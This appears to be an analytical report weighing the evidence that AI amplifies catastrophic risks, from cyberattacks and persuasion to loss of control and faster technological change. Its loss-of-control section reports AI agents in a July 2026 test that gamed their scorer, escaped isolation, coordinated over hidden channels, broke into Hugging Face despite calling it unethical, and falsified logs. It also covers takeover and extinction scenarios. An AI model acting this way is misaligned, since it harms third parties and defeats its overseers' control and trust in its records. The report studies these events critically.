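AI companies and governments haven't waited for firmer evidence. Hong and colleagues note that both have named AI's effect on biological security as one of the most important emerging risks to study. A company may sensibly add safeguards to a model because it cannot rule out serious uplift. But that decision reflects how much uncertainty the company will accept, so an assessor shouldn't count it as a further measurement of the danger.

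### Cyberattacks

The evidence that AI worsens the danger of cyberattacks is clearer. AI agents can now carry out long intrusions with little human help, and their abilities are growing quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete by themselves. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, a 2.8-fold increase in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, almost a sixfold increase in a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI isn't sure whether they mark the start of a faster one.

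AISI also tests models on simulated networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Claude Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery, in three of ten attempts. No model had done that before. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

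Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent. But an attacker doesn't need a reliable tool. With a 30 per cent chance of success each time, ten attempts would give a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures.

These tests began after the attacker had gained initial access to the network, so they left out one of the obstacles that a real attacker faces. In 2026, however, AI agents gained access to real government websites without permission.

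A cyberattack becomes a catastrophe only if it causes failures that are very widespread and hard to reverse. The NotPetya attack of 2017, one of the costliest on record, did roughly 10 billion dollars of damage. The lower threshold that RAND's researchers discuss for a global catastrophe is 10 trillion dollars, a thousand times as much. An attack that left several large countries without power for months might reach it. But engineers would be restoring service throughout, and a successful attack on one simulated control system is weak evidence that anyone could keep thousands of different systems disabled.

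Cyberattacks could do more harm by making another danger worse. For example, an intruder might feed false data to a nuclear early-warning system or disable hospitals during a pandemic. In the analysis that Fakti.bg summarises, Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hacking an automated nuclear system could have catastrophic consequences.

### Persuasion and disinformation

The Clock's board worries about disinformation because it hampers the response to other dangers. AI would have to be good at changing minds to worsen this problem, and there is now strong evidence that it is.

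*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, describes four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The researchers announced their methods in advance and compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion contest, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared beforehand and could win a £1,000 bonus. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

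AI's advantage seems to come from how quickly it can supply a large amount of information. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human typing speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. A website might be able to use similar limits as a safeguard, but it could not impose them on everyone else.

The experiments fall well short of showing that AI persuasion could lead to catastrophe. Persuading someone to donate to a children's charity is different from persuading them to ignore an evacuation order or refuse a vaccine, and someone who has been persuaded hasn't necessarily been deceived. Outside an experiment, people also hear from friends, doctors and rival campaigns, some of whom may use AI too. Finding out whether AI makes people less willing to act against a pandemic or climate change would require a study that tracked their behavior over months.

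Past fakes have had mixed results. Dnes.bg describes a 2022 video in which a fake President Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms, but Ukraine went on fighting. A 2023 fake did convince people that President Putin had announced a full military mobilisation. Dumbacher worries more about fakes deceiving leaders than about them deceiving the public. She argues that the result could be catastrophic if a fake deceived an American president for even a few minutes.

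Her argument is more plausible for nuclear war than for slower dangers, because a leader who expects missiles within minutes has little time to check a video. For climate change, there is time to correct any single lie, so the concern is a steady supply of falsehoods that wears down public support over many years.

It is hard to say how much of the supply of false claims AI is responsible for. False claims about vaccines spread widely during the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly before ChatGPT existed. The counterfactual test therefore requires an estimate of how much AI worsens a problem that people can create without it. Cheap fakes in every language might make the problem much worse. Or the public may already see as many false claims as it has time to read, in which case more would change little.

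### Protective uses

Several of these studies also measured benefits. In the biology trial, participants with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner than the others, a routine task in medical research. The persuasion experiments raised extra money for children. If AI can increase donations, it might also persuade people to accept a vaccine or leave a flood zone, although Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that.

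Some results from the nuclear studies are also encouraging. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, every model advised against it in at least 99 per cent of its answers. But the same models were less cooperative on arms control, and two of them, GLM and Gemini, chose not to cooperate with an agreement about 70 per cent of the time. In a follow-up test that let models reject the listed options, 14 of 24 answers on arms control rejected them and proposed conditional cooperation instead. Some of the apparent reluctance may therefore result from offering only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" as options.

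In cybersecurity, an AI agent that can move through a company's network could also help the company fix its weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how quickly organisations fix the weaknesses they find, which a test of attacking skill cannot measure. Hospitals and water companies with old equipment and few engineers would probably be slower than a large bank.

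The evidence doesn't show that AI has either prevented a catastrophe or brought one closer. An assessor who accepts laboratory results as evidence of harm should also accept them as evidence of benefit.

### Comparison with the evidence for the hazards themselves

There is much more direct evidence about the underlying hazards. Published estimates of each country's nuclear stockpile add up to around 12,000 warheads. The bombing of two cities and more than 2,000 test explosions have shown what these weapons do. Thermometers have recorded more than a century of warming. Researchers have estimated the death tolls of the 1918–1920 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, although the figures are uncertain. AI has no comparable record, which is one reason RAND's researchers rated the evidence on AI as the weakest for any of the six dangers they assessed.

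Much of that evidence, though, concerns how bad a catastrophe would be. When AI amplifies an existing danger, it may mainly change how likely a catastrophe is. An AI-assisted nuclear war would use the same warheads as any other, so the research on blast, fire and famine applies to both. The evidence on AI's effect should therefore be compared with the evidence on the probability of nuclear war, which is also poor.

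The historical record is little help in estimating the risk of nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but even if the yearly risk were 3.6 per cent, there would be about a one in 20 chance of going 81 years without such use. Payne adds that we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use, which may make restraint look more dependable than it is.

A change caused by AI would be even harder to detect. If AI raised the yearly risk from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the expected number of nuclear wars over the next 20 years would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Twenty years of peace would be the most likely outcome at either rate, and one war would be consistent with both. Climate scientists have less of this difficulty because thousands of instruments record changes in temperature every day.

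Pandemics fall somewhere in between, since researchers can learn little about engineered outbreaks from the record of natural ones. For both nuclear war and engineered pandemics, they are left with RAND's method of examining each step towards disaster separately. They could learn more about those steps from larger laboratory trials and exercises with real officers long before they could from the historical record.

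## How strong is the evidence that AI itself could cause a catastrophe?

Loss of control is the main way AI itself could be a hazard. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the case rests on an argument about future systems, tests of present ones and, since July 2026, a serious incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The incident is strong evidence for some steps of the argument but weak evidence for the last step, worldwide harm, and an index of catastrophes requires evidence of that step.

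### A chain of four links

The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers build AI systems that can plan and act over long periods at least as well as skilled people.
2. Some of these systems pursue aims that nobody intended.
3. People fail to notice, or they notice and cannot correct or stop the systems.
4. The systems go on to do harm on a worldwide scale.

A catastrophe requires all four links, so disagreements about single links become very large disagreements about the overall probability. In a hypothetical case where each link has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold, the probability of catastrophe is 41 per cent. At 50 per cent per link it is 6 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is 1 in 10,000. A system clever enough to evade its developers would probably also be better at doing harm, so someone who estimates each link in isolation and multiplies the results will tend to get too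 low a figure.

The second link has a fairly ordinary explanation in how developers train models. They reward results they can measure, which are seldom exactly what they want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early example, a program for a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Engineers call this reward hacking, and it requires neither malice nor awareness. More capable systems may find more far-reaching shortcuts. Access, computing power and freedom from interruption also help with almost any aim, as in the earlier case of the seized power network.

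Specialists disagree about how strong the overall case is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes one of the most alarmed positions, arguing that the default course of AI development has an "unacceptably high likelihood" of leading to human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February and written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more guarded. It concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, and warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous behaviour.

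### What happened in July 2026

In July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill with a test called ExploitGym, without many of the safeguards it applies to its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around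 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours, but they had also read the published description of the test and inferred that the scorer would fail anyone who cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the operation did not improve the agents' scores. Early reports had described the break-in as an attempt to steal answers, which Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the models were looking for in Hugging Face's datasets.

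Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team closed one route and accidentally wiped the agents' messages, but the agents had a new channel by 8 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, eight days after agents began running commands on Hugging Face's computers and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

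Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported escapes similar to OpenAI's, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model after internal safety tests. That decision is evidence of the company's concern, but it doesn't show what the model could have done outside a test.

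### How far the incidents support the first three links

The July incident is much stronger evidence of capability than a test score. The agents kept a joint project going for days, divided the work, and found flaws in software that its makers didn't know about. Prominent sceptics had already begun to accept part of this. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with three colleagues in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. The best reason for doubt is that this ability may not extend to other kinds of task. A hacking agent finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, and it can make thousands of attempts, while running a factory or a military campaign gives much slower feedback. The agents also got in one another's way, and OpenAI describes the group as less than "a perfectly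 coherent intelligence".

The incident is strongest as evidence for the second link, unintended aims. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions allowed only one way of completing each task. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, and found that the agents often described the attack as out of scope or unethical but went ahead anyway. Of the 533 agents using the message channel while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent soon took part. Some ran experiments to help the others even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks, which is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to get a good score.

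But the agents had a very narrow aim, which was to pass a test, and nothing in the published accounts points to a lasting aim of gaining power over people. A Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to join, and one wrote of the break-in, "clearly unethical. We won't." When OpenAI later reran the test with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, it found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That reduction is impressive, but a company that runs millions of agents could still see some attacks.

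It is unknown whether the same agents would have done something much worse under other circumstances. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave that question out, along with how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its work and say they can't rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably reliable because the investigators could check them against samples, but their account of motives is less reliable.

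The evidence for the third link, escape from correction, is mixed. The agents got round their isolation twice and operated for days before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents were trying to fool software, though the same techniques would work on records that people read.

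Once OpenAI understood the problem, it stopped the test runs and locked away the model, and there is no report that the model resisted. The company estimates that its monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. That estimate may be generous because it is for the system as it stood in August, after the company had spent weeks studying the incident.

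*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, blames people for the incident and warns about inflated claims. This view has considerable merit, since OpenAI admits that it left off safeguards it already had. But it is a weaker objection to the loss-of-control argument than it seems, because the argument's third link requires only that people fail to stop an AI system, even if they could have, and people often fail by neglecting warnings. July's events did not test whether a system could hold out against people who were watching for it and trying to shut it down.

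These events provide hardly any support for the fourth link. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, but it concedes that the incidents so far have done no significant damage. OpenAI also calls what happened in July a "warning shot". The term is apt if later incidents are likely to be worse, which is disputed.

### Could an AI system kill everyone?

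RAND published a separate study of the fourth link, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. The team counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and studied whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

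The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and the deliberate heating of the planet. It found that even if an AI system launched every warhead in the world, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered.

The RAND team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system would have to find and kill them by other means. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team could not determine whether this was a likely risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

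Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because survivors could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team calls this a "true extinction threat", and of the scenarios studied, it came closest to disproving their hypothesis. It is also the scenario in which AI's role is least clear, as the team found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in bringing it about.

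In every scenario, an AI system would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and a way to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer concludes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that a system lacking any of the four would fail. He thinks someone could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The agents in the July attack had none of them in full. They could conceal some of their actions, but they ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded on 12 July partly because many of their runs had ended.

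The RAND study is good evidence that extinction would be very hard to bring about. It is much less reassuring about a global catastrophe, defined in the UN briefing as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity. To cause harm on that scale, an AI system wouldn't have to hunt down isolated communities or outlast the people who maintain it, and it might not need to intend mass death. For example, many people could die if an AI agent cut off power to several large countries for months while pursuing some other aim. RAND's team did not examine cases of that kind.

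In the comments on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the reply argues that an AI system in control of a population could order some people to kill others, or have them make weapons under a false pretext, and would not need to act quickly. This is a fair criticism of scenarios in which people remain free to resist until the end. People under the system's control could also keep its power stations running, which would remove one of Vermeer's obstacles. But the argument depends on the system having already gained control over everyone, the step with the least evidence behind it.

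### Losing control without an escape

People might also lose control without any AI system escaping. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after people's interests partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI took over most of the work people do, institutions would have less reason to respond to the public, and votes and strikes would have less influence. Each organisation would have good reason to hand over one more task, and any that refused would risk falling behind its competitors. Eventually people might be unable to change course even if nearly all of them wanted to.

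This argument avoids the weakest parts of the four-link chain because it doesn't require a weapon or an AI that rebels. Every AI could be doing exactly what its owner asked. The World Economic Forum's warning about a gradual loss of control describes much the same process. Countries that live on oil revenue provide some historical support. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens and, some political scientists argue, answer to them less.

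The obvious objection is that a slow process leaves time to react. Governments can pass laws that reserve decisions for people, and such laws would be easiest to pass now, while voters still have power. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect nearly the opposite outcome. According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. Researchers could begin to test the two predictions by studying how often the people who supervise AI systems overrule them, and what happens to those who do.

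Gradual disempowerment is also awkward to put in an index. It could kill no one and still permanently end humanity's ability to shape its own future, so it would fall outside the US Congress's definition of existential risk, which covers only extinction. Assessors also could not name a particular date on which it had happened.

### The sceptical case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

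The sceptics' case is strongest on the fourth link. A new ability in a laboratory has little effect on the world until companies build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. This takes years, during which people find and fix faults. An AI system can't misuse a power grid or a weapons factory that nobody has given it access to, and the organisations that run such things tend to be cautious. A sceptic can accept every fact about what happened in July and still point out that a badly run test led to repair costs, not a catastrophe.

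In an essay of 21 May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan admit a limit to this argument, which is that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an agent that gets out of a test, as with OpenAI's research model, which Hugging Face had not decided to adopt.

Their answer to such risks is resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. They think restricting what AI companies may build or release would be brittle, because rivals can match the leading models within months. OpenAI's account of July gives this some support, since the company expects other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. But resilience works best against harm that society can survive and learn from. If the first serious failure could be permanent, as those who fear loss of control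 believe, society might be unable to improve its defences afterwards.

This reflects a disagreement about whether a vastly superhuman system is possible at all. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized" (quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*), and they don't claim that their account of human control would apply to it. Someone who expects such systems within ten years can therefore agree with much of their essay and still reject its conclusion.

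Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives a different reason for restraint. It accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that researchers with limited resources should address more urgent harms first. Part of its case was evidence that progress had recently slowed, and that evidence is now badly out of date. The argument about priorities still holds, but it doesn't bear on whether the extreme risk is real.

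### A fair standard for something that has never happened

ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would require something either unprecedented or historically very improbable, which leaves researchers deeply uncertain about it. An assessor who required a past example would have to remove AI from the index, but would also have to remove full-scale nuclear war, which nobody proposes even though it has never happened either.

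Nuclear weapons clearly give leaders the means to cause a catastrophe, but it is uncertain whether a leader will ever order their use. AI agents have already acted against their instructions on a large scale, but nobody has shown that an AI system has the means to kill hundreds of millions of people.

That also affects how much weight a near miss deserves as evidence. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, only a few more human decisions would have led to catastrophe, because everything else was in place. In July 2026, the AI would have needed different aims, access to dangerous physical systems and a way to survive being switched off. Both events are evidence, but the Soviet alarm came far closer to disaster.

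An assessor can still learn from the July incident by asking how likely it would be on each view. Suppose the assessor had put a 10 per cent chance on the idea that capable agents will often override their instructions when a task blocks them, and considered an incident like July's four times as likely if that idea was true as if it was false. The incident should raise the 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. It should change the assessor's estimate of whether such agents could cause worldwide harm much less, because people who think they could and people who think they couldn't would both expect roughly this at this stage, an attack on one company.

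Evidence should be able to lower the estimate of the risk as well as raise it. If assessors count bad behaviour as confirmation of the danger but treat good behaviour as proof that the system is hiding it, no evidence could count against loss of control, and the claim would be useless to them. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction should therefore lower the estimate somewhat. Likewise, sceptics who dismissed loss of control because no AI system had ever broken out and attacked a third party need a new argument or a different conclusion.

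How much evidence is enough also depends on how it will be used. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on harm that has already occurred. Vermeer, similarly, opposes shutting down AI development over a "highly uncertain catastrophe" but supports research on AI safety. Listing a danger in an index, by contrast, restricts nobody, so it can reasonably require less evidence, provided the entry states how weak the evidence is for the final link.

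Assessors could get better evidence for the earlier links. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, including how the behaviour arose in training. Aviation authorities have long done something similar after crashes and near misses. For now, assessors have to rely largely on incidents that companies notice and choose to disclose. In July, for example, the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

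## Does faster technological change raise the risk of catastrophe?

AI could also make a catastrophe more likely without directly harming anyone, by accelerating technology in general. Willis and colleagues name "the rate and nature of technological change" as one of four factors behind changes in catastrophic risk. The others are the maturity of global governance, failures of human development that threaten social stability, and interactions among the hazards. They don't claim that faster change is always worse, and their entry on pandemics acknowledges that science and technology also help people manage an outbreak, which could make it less severe.

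An index that scored the speed of technological change as a danger would rely on the claims that AI is increasing that speed and that faster change raises the total risk of catastrophe. Evidence for the first claim is growing but comes largely from AI companies, and some economists dispute the second.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most of the measurements concern research on AI itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the main ones:

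| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own staff's estimates of how much Claude speeds up their work | About fourfold |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day, from 2024 to spring 2026 | Up about eightfold |
| Anthropic | How often a model made better research decisions than human researchers | 64% in April 2026; 50% for models released in 2025 |
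| OpenAI | Share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools | Up 100-fold in six months |
| METR | Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity gains | 1.4-fold to twofold |

None of these figures measures the pace of AI research as a whole. A company can write more code or use far more computing power without getting better results. People also misjudge their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and they cite an influential 2025 study in which AI made experienced programmers slower.

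Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before, which limits how much faster the whole job can go. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into this limit because its staff now struggle to review all the code that Claude produces.

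Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more researchers or computer chips. For that to happen, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past trends, making training methods about 2.7 times more efficient raises a model's score by roughly 6.5 points. They assume that efficiency grows in step with research effort, since each has roughly tripled every year. Progress would then keep accelerating on its own if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

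They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point, based on a fourfold speed-up over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. If the true speed-up was only twofold, the gain was about 4 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold speed-up.

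Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, though they think the gain per point is rising. They call the calculation very rough and have almost no direct evidence on how much improved models contribute to research. Progress could still be fast or speeding up, because companies keep adding chips and staff.

Those additions could become harder to make, because Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. However, The Decoder reports in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* that Anthropic considers a stall in AI progress unlikely because it sees no sign of levelling off.

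### Evidence from outside AI research

RAND is concerned with technology in general, which much less of the evidence covers. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming, mathematics and some kinds of chemistry, before it speeds up messier work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 business executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

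In biology, speeding up one task may not speed up the whole project. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with AI grew cells sooner but were no more likely to complete the core tasks. Some steps also take a fixed time, because cells and infections develop at their own pace. To tell whether AI is hastening the creation of something like mirror bacteria, an assessor would need to know how much time it saves trained biologists over an entire project.

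### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom makes the best-known argument that technological progress could end in disaster. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put back a ball they have drawn, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

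His main example is an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In the imaginary history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them the secret, and someone else would soon discover it anyway. Governments could try to confiscate all the glass or batteries, but extortionists, or people who just wanted to see what would happen, would still destroy many cities.

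Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

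The hypothesis itself is about how far technology advances, regardless of speed. An unprepared world that draws a black ball in 2090 is no safer than one that draws it in 2060. Speed matters if governments need a fixed amount of time to prepare. Suppose they can see a dangerous technology coming and need eight years to build a defence. If the technology arrives in ten years, they will be ready. If AI brings it forward to five years, the world is unprotected for three. But if AI also halves the time needed to build the defence, to four years, the gap disappears.

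Defences could fall behind, partly because laws and international agreements depend on negotiation, which AI may not speed up much. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden jumps in AI's abilities would leave less time to put safeguards in place, and that a small technical lead could become a large difference in power between companies or countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes AI governance and evaluation as already struggling to match the technology's pace. That supports the general worry but doesn't establish how many months or years the safeguards are behind, which an assessor would need to know.

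### Time spent in danger

The opposing argument starts from a distinction Bostrom also made, between state risks and transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having thousands of nuclear weapons ready to launch. A transition risk comes from the change to a new condition. For example, a house with faulty wiring has a state risk, because every year brings another chance of fire. Rewiring the house ends that danger but carries a transition risk, because a careless electrician could start a fire. The owner should have the work done soon, but hurrying the electrician might be a mistake.

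Commentators who favour rapid AI development sometimes overlook the difference between starting sooner and working faster. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, gives the example of ten steps to safe AI and argues that taking them in five years rather than 20 means less time exposed to the risks. This lowers the total risk if each year carries a fixed risk. If the risk comes from each step instead, going faster does not lower the total, and raises it if people make more mistakes when they rush.

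According to the reference entry *state vs step risk*, AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk, and transition risks give no general reason either to hurry or to delay. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book on AI, Bostrom doesn't welcome rapid progress in computer hardware because he thinks the state risks of a world without advanced AI are low compared with the risk of the transition to it.

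Faster science can also lengthen a dangerous period by making it begin earlier. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a "time of perils" that new technology brings on. If science moves ahead by a year, humanity spends an extra year in that period. Under the paper's assumptions, the speed-up lowers the overall risk of extinction only if better science also cuts the yearly risk by about 2 per cent of its level, a modest requirement.

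### Would a richer world buy more safety?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) contains the most developed model in which faster technological change reduces risk. In its simplest version, the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is, and the world passes through each level of technology once. The total risk is found by multiplying the yearly danger at each level by the years spent there, then adding the results. Faster progress lowers this total by shortening the time at every level, unless a catastrophe was certain anyway. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice because even a small yearly danger builds up. At 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years is 86 per cent.

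This version gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will ever be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption in exchange for safety. The yearly danger becomes

k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the danger doubles. If society instead keeps its consumption at the old level and spends all the extra wealth on safety, x halves. That cuts the danger by a factor of four, so overall it falls to half of what it was.

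A poor society in the model accepts new dangers because it badly needs the extra consumption. A rich one gains less from consuming more and has more to lose, so it pays for safety. The danger therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", similar to the curve economists have proposed for pollution. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this likely, based on economic research.

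In one simulation, the risk of a human-made existential catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent a year now and starts to fall around 2050, which gives humanity a 65 per cent chance of avoiding one altogether. A sudden ten-year jump in technology today would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. The simulation is an illustration, not a forecast, but it suggests that the benefit of speed could be fragile, since a transition risk of just over 1 per cent from the jump itself would cancel it.

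The model also assumes that every technology speeds up equally, which AI seems unlikely to cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while other technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. AI could cause a milder version of this if it sped up software and laboratory design but not lawmaking. The benefit of wealth also depends on people becoming richer, and so far AI has changed programming much more than the incomes that would pay for safety.

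Critics doubt that governments would behave as the model requires. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, one commenter objects that even rich countries may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered. *Summary*, an outline of the philosopher Thorstad's paper on existential risk, describes his different objection to the 2020 version, which is that it links the danger to consumption when new technology probably drives the most worrying risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their later model answers Thorstad because its danger rises directly with technology. They have no similar answer to the objection about fear of conquest. They assume good policy and accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

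Trammell and Aschenbrenner's findings on transition risk are much less favourable to speed. If society moves twice as fast, a transition takes half as long. The total risk then stays the same if the yearly risk doubles, but it doubles if the yearly risk quadruples. Good policy helps more when one safety measure covers many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new diseases does, than when every laboratory needs its own equipment. They don't claim to have settled which case is more realistic.

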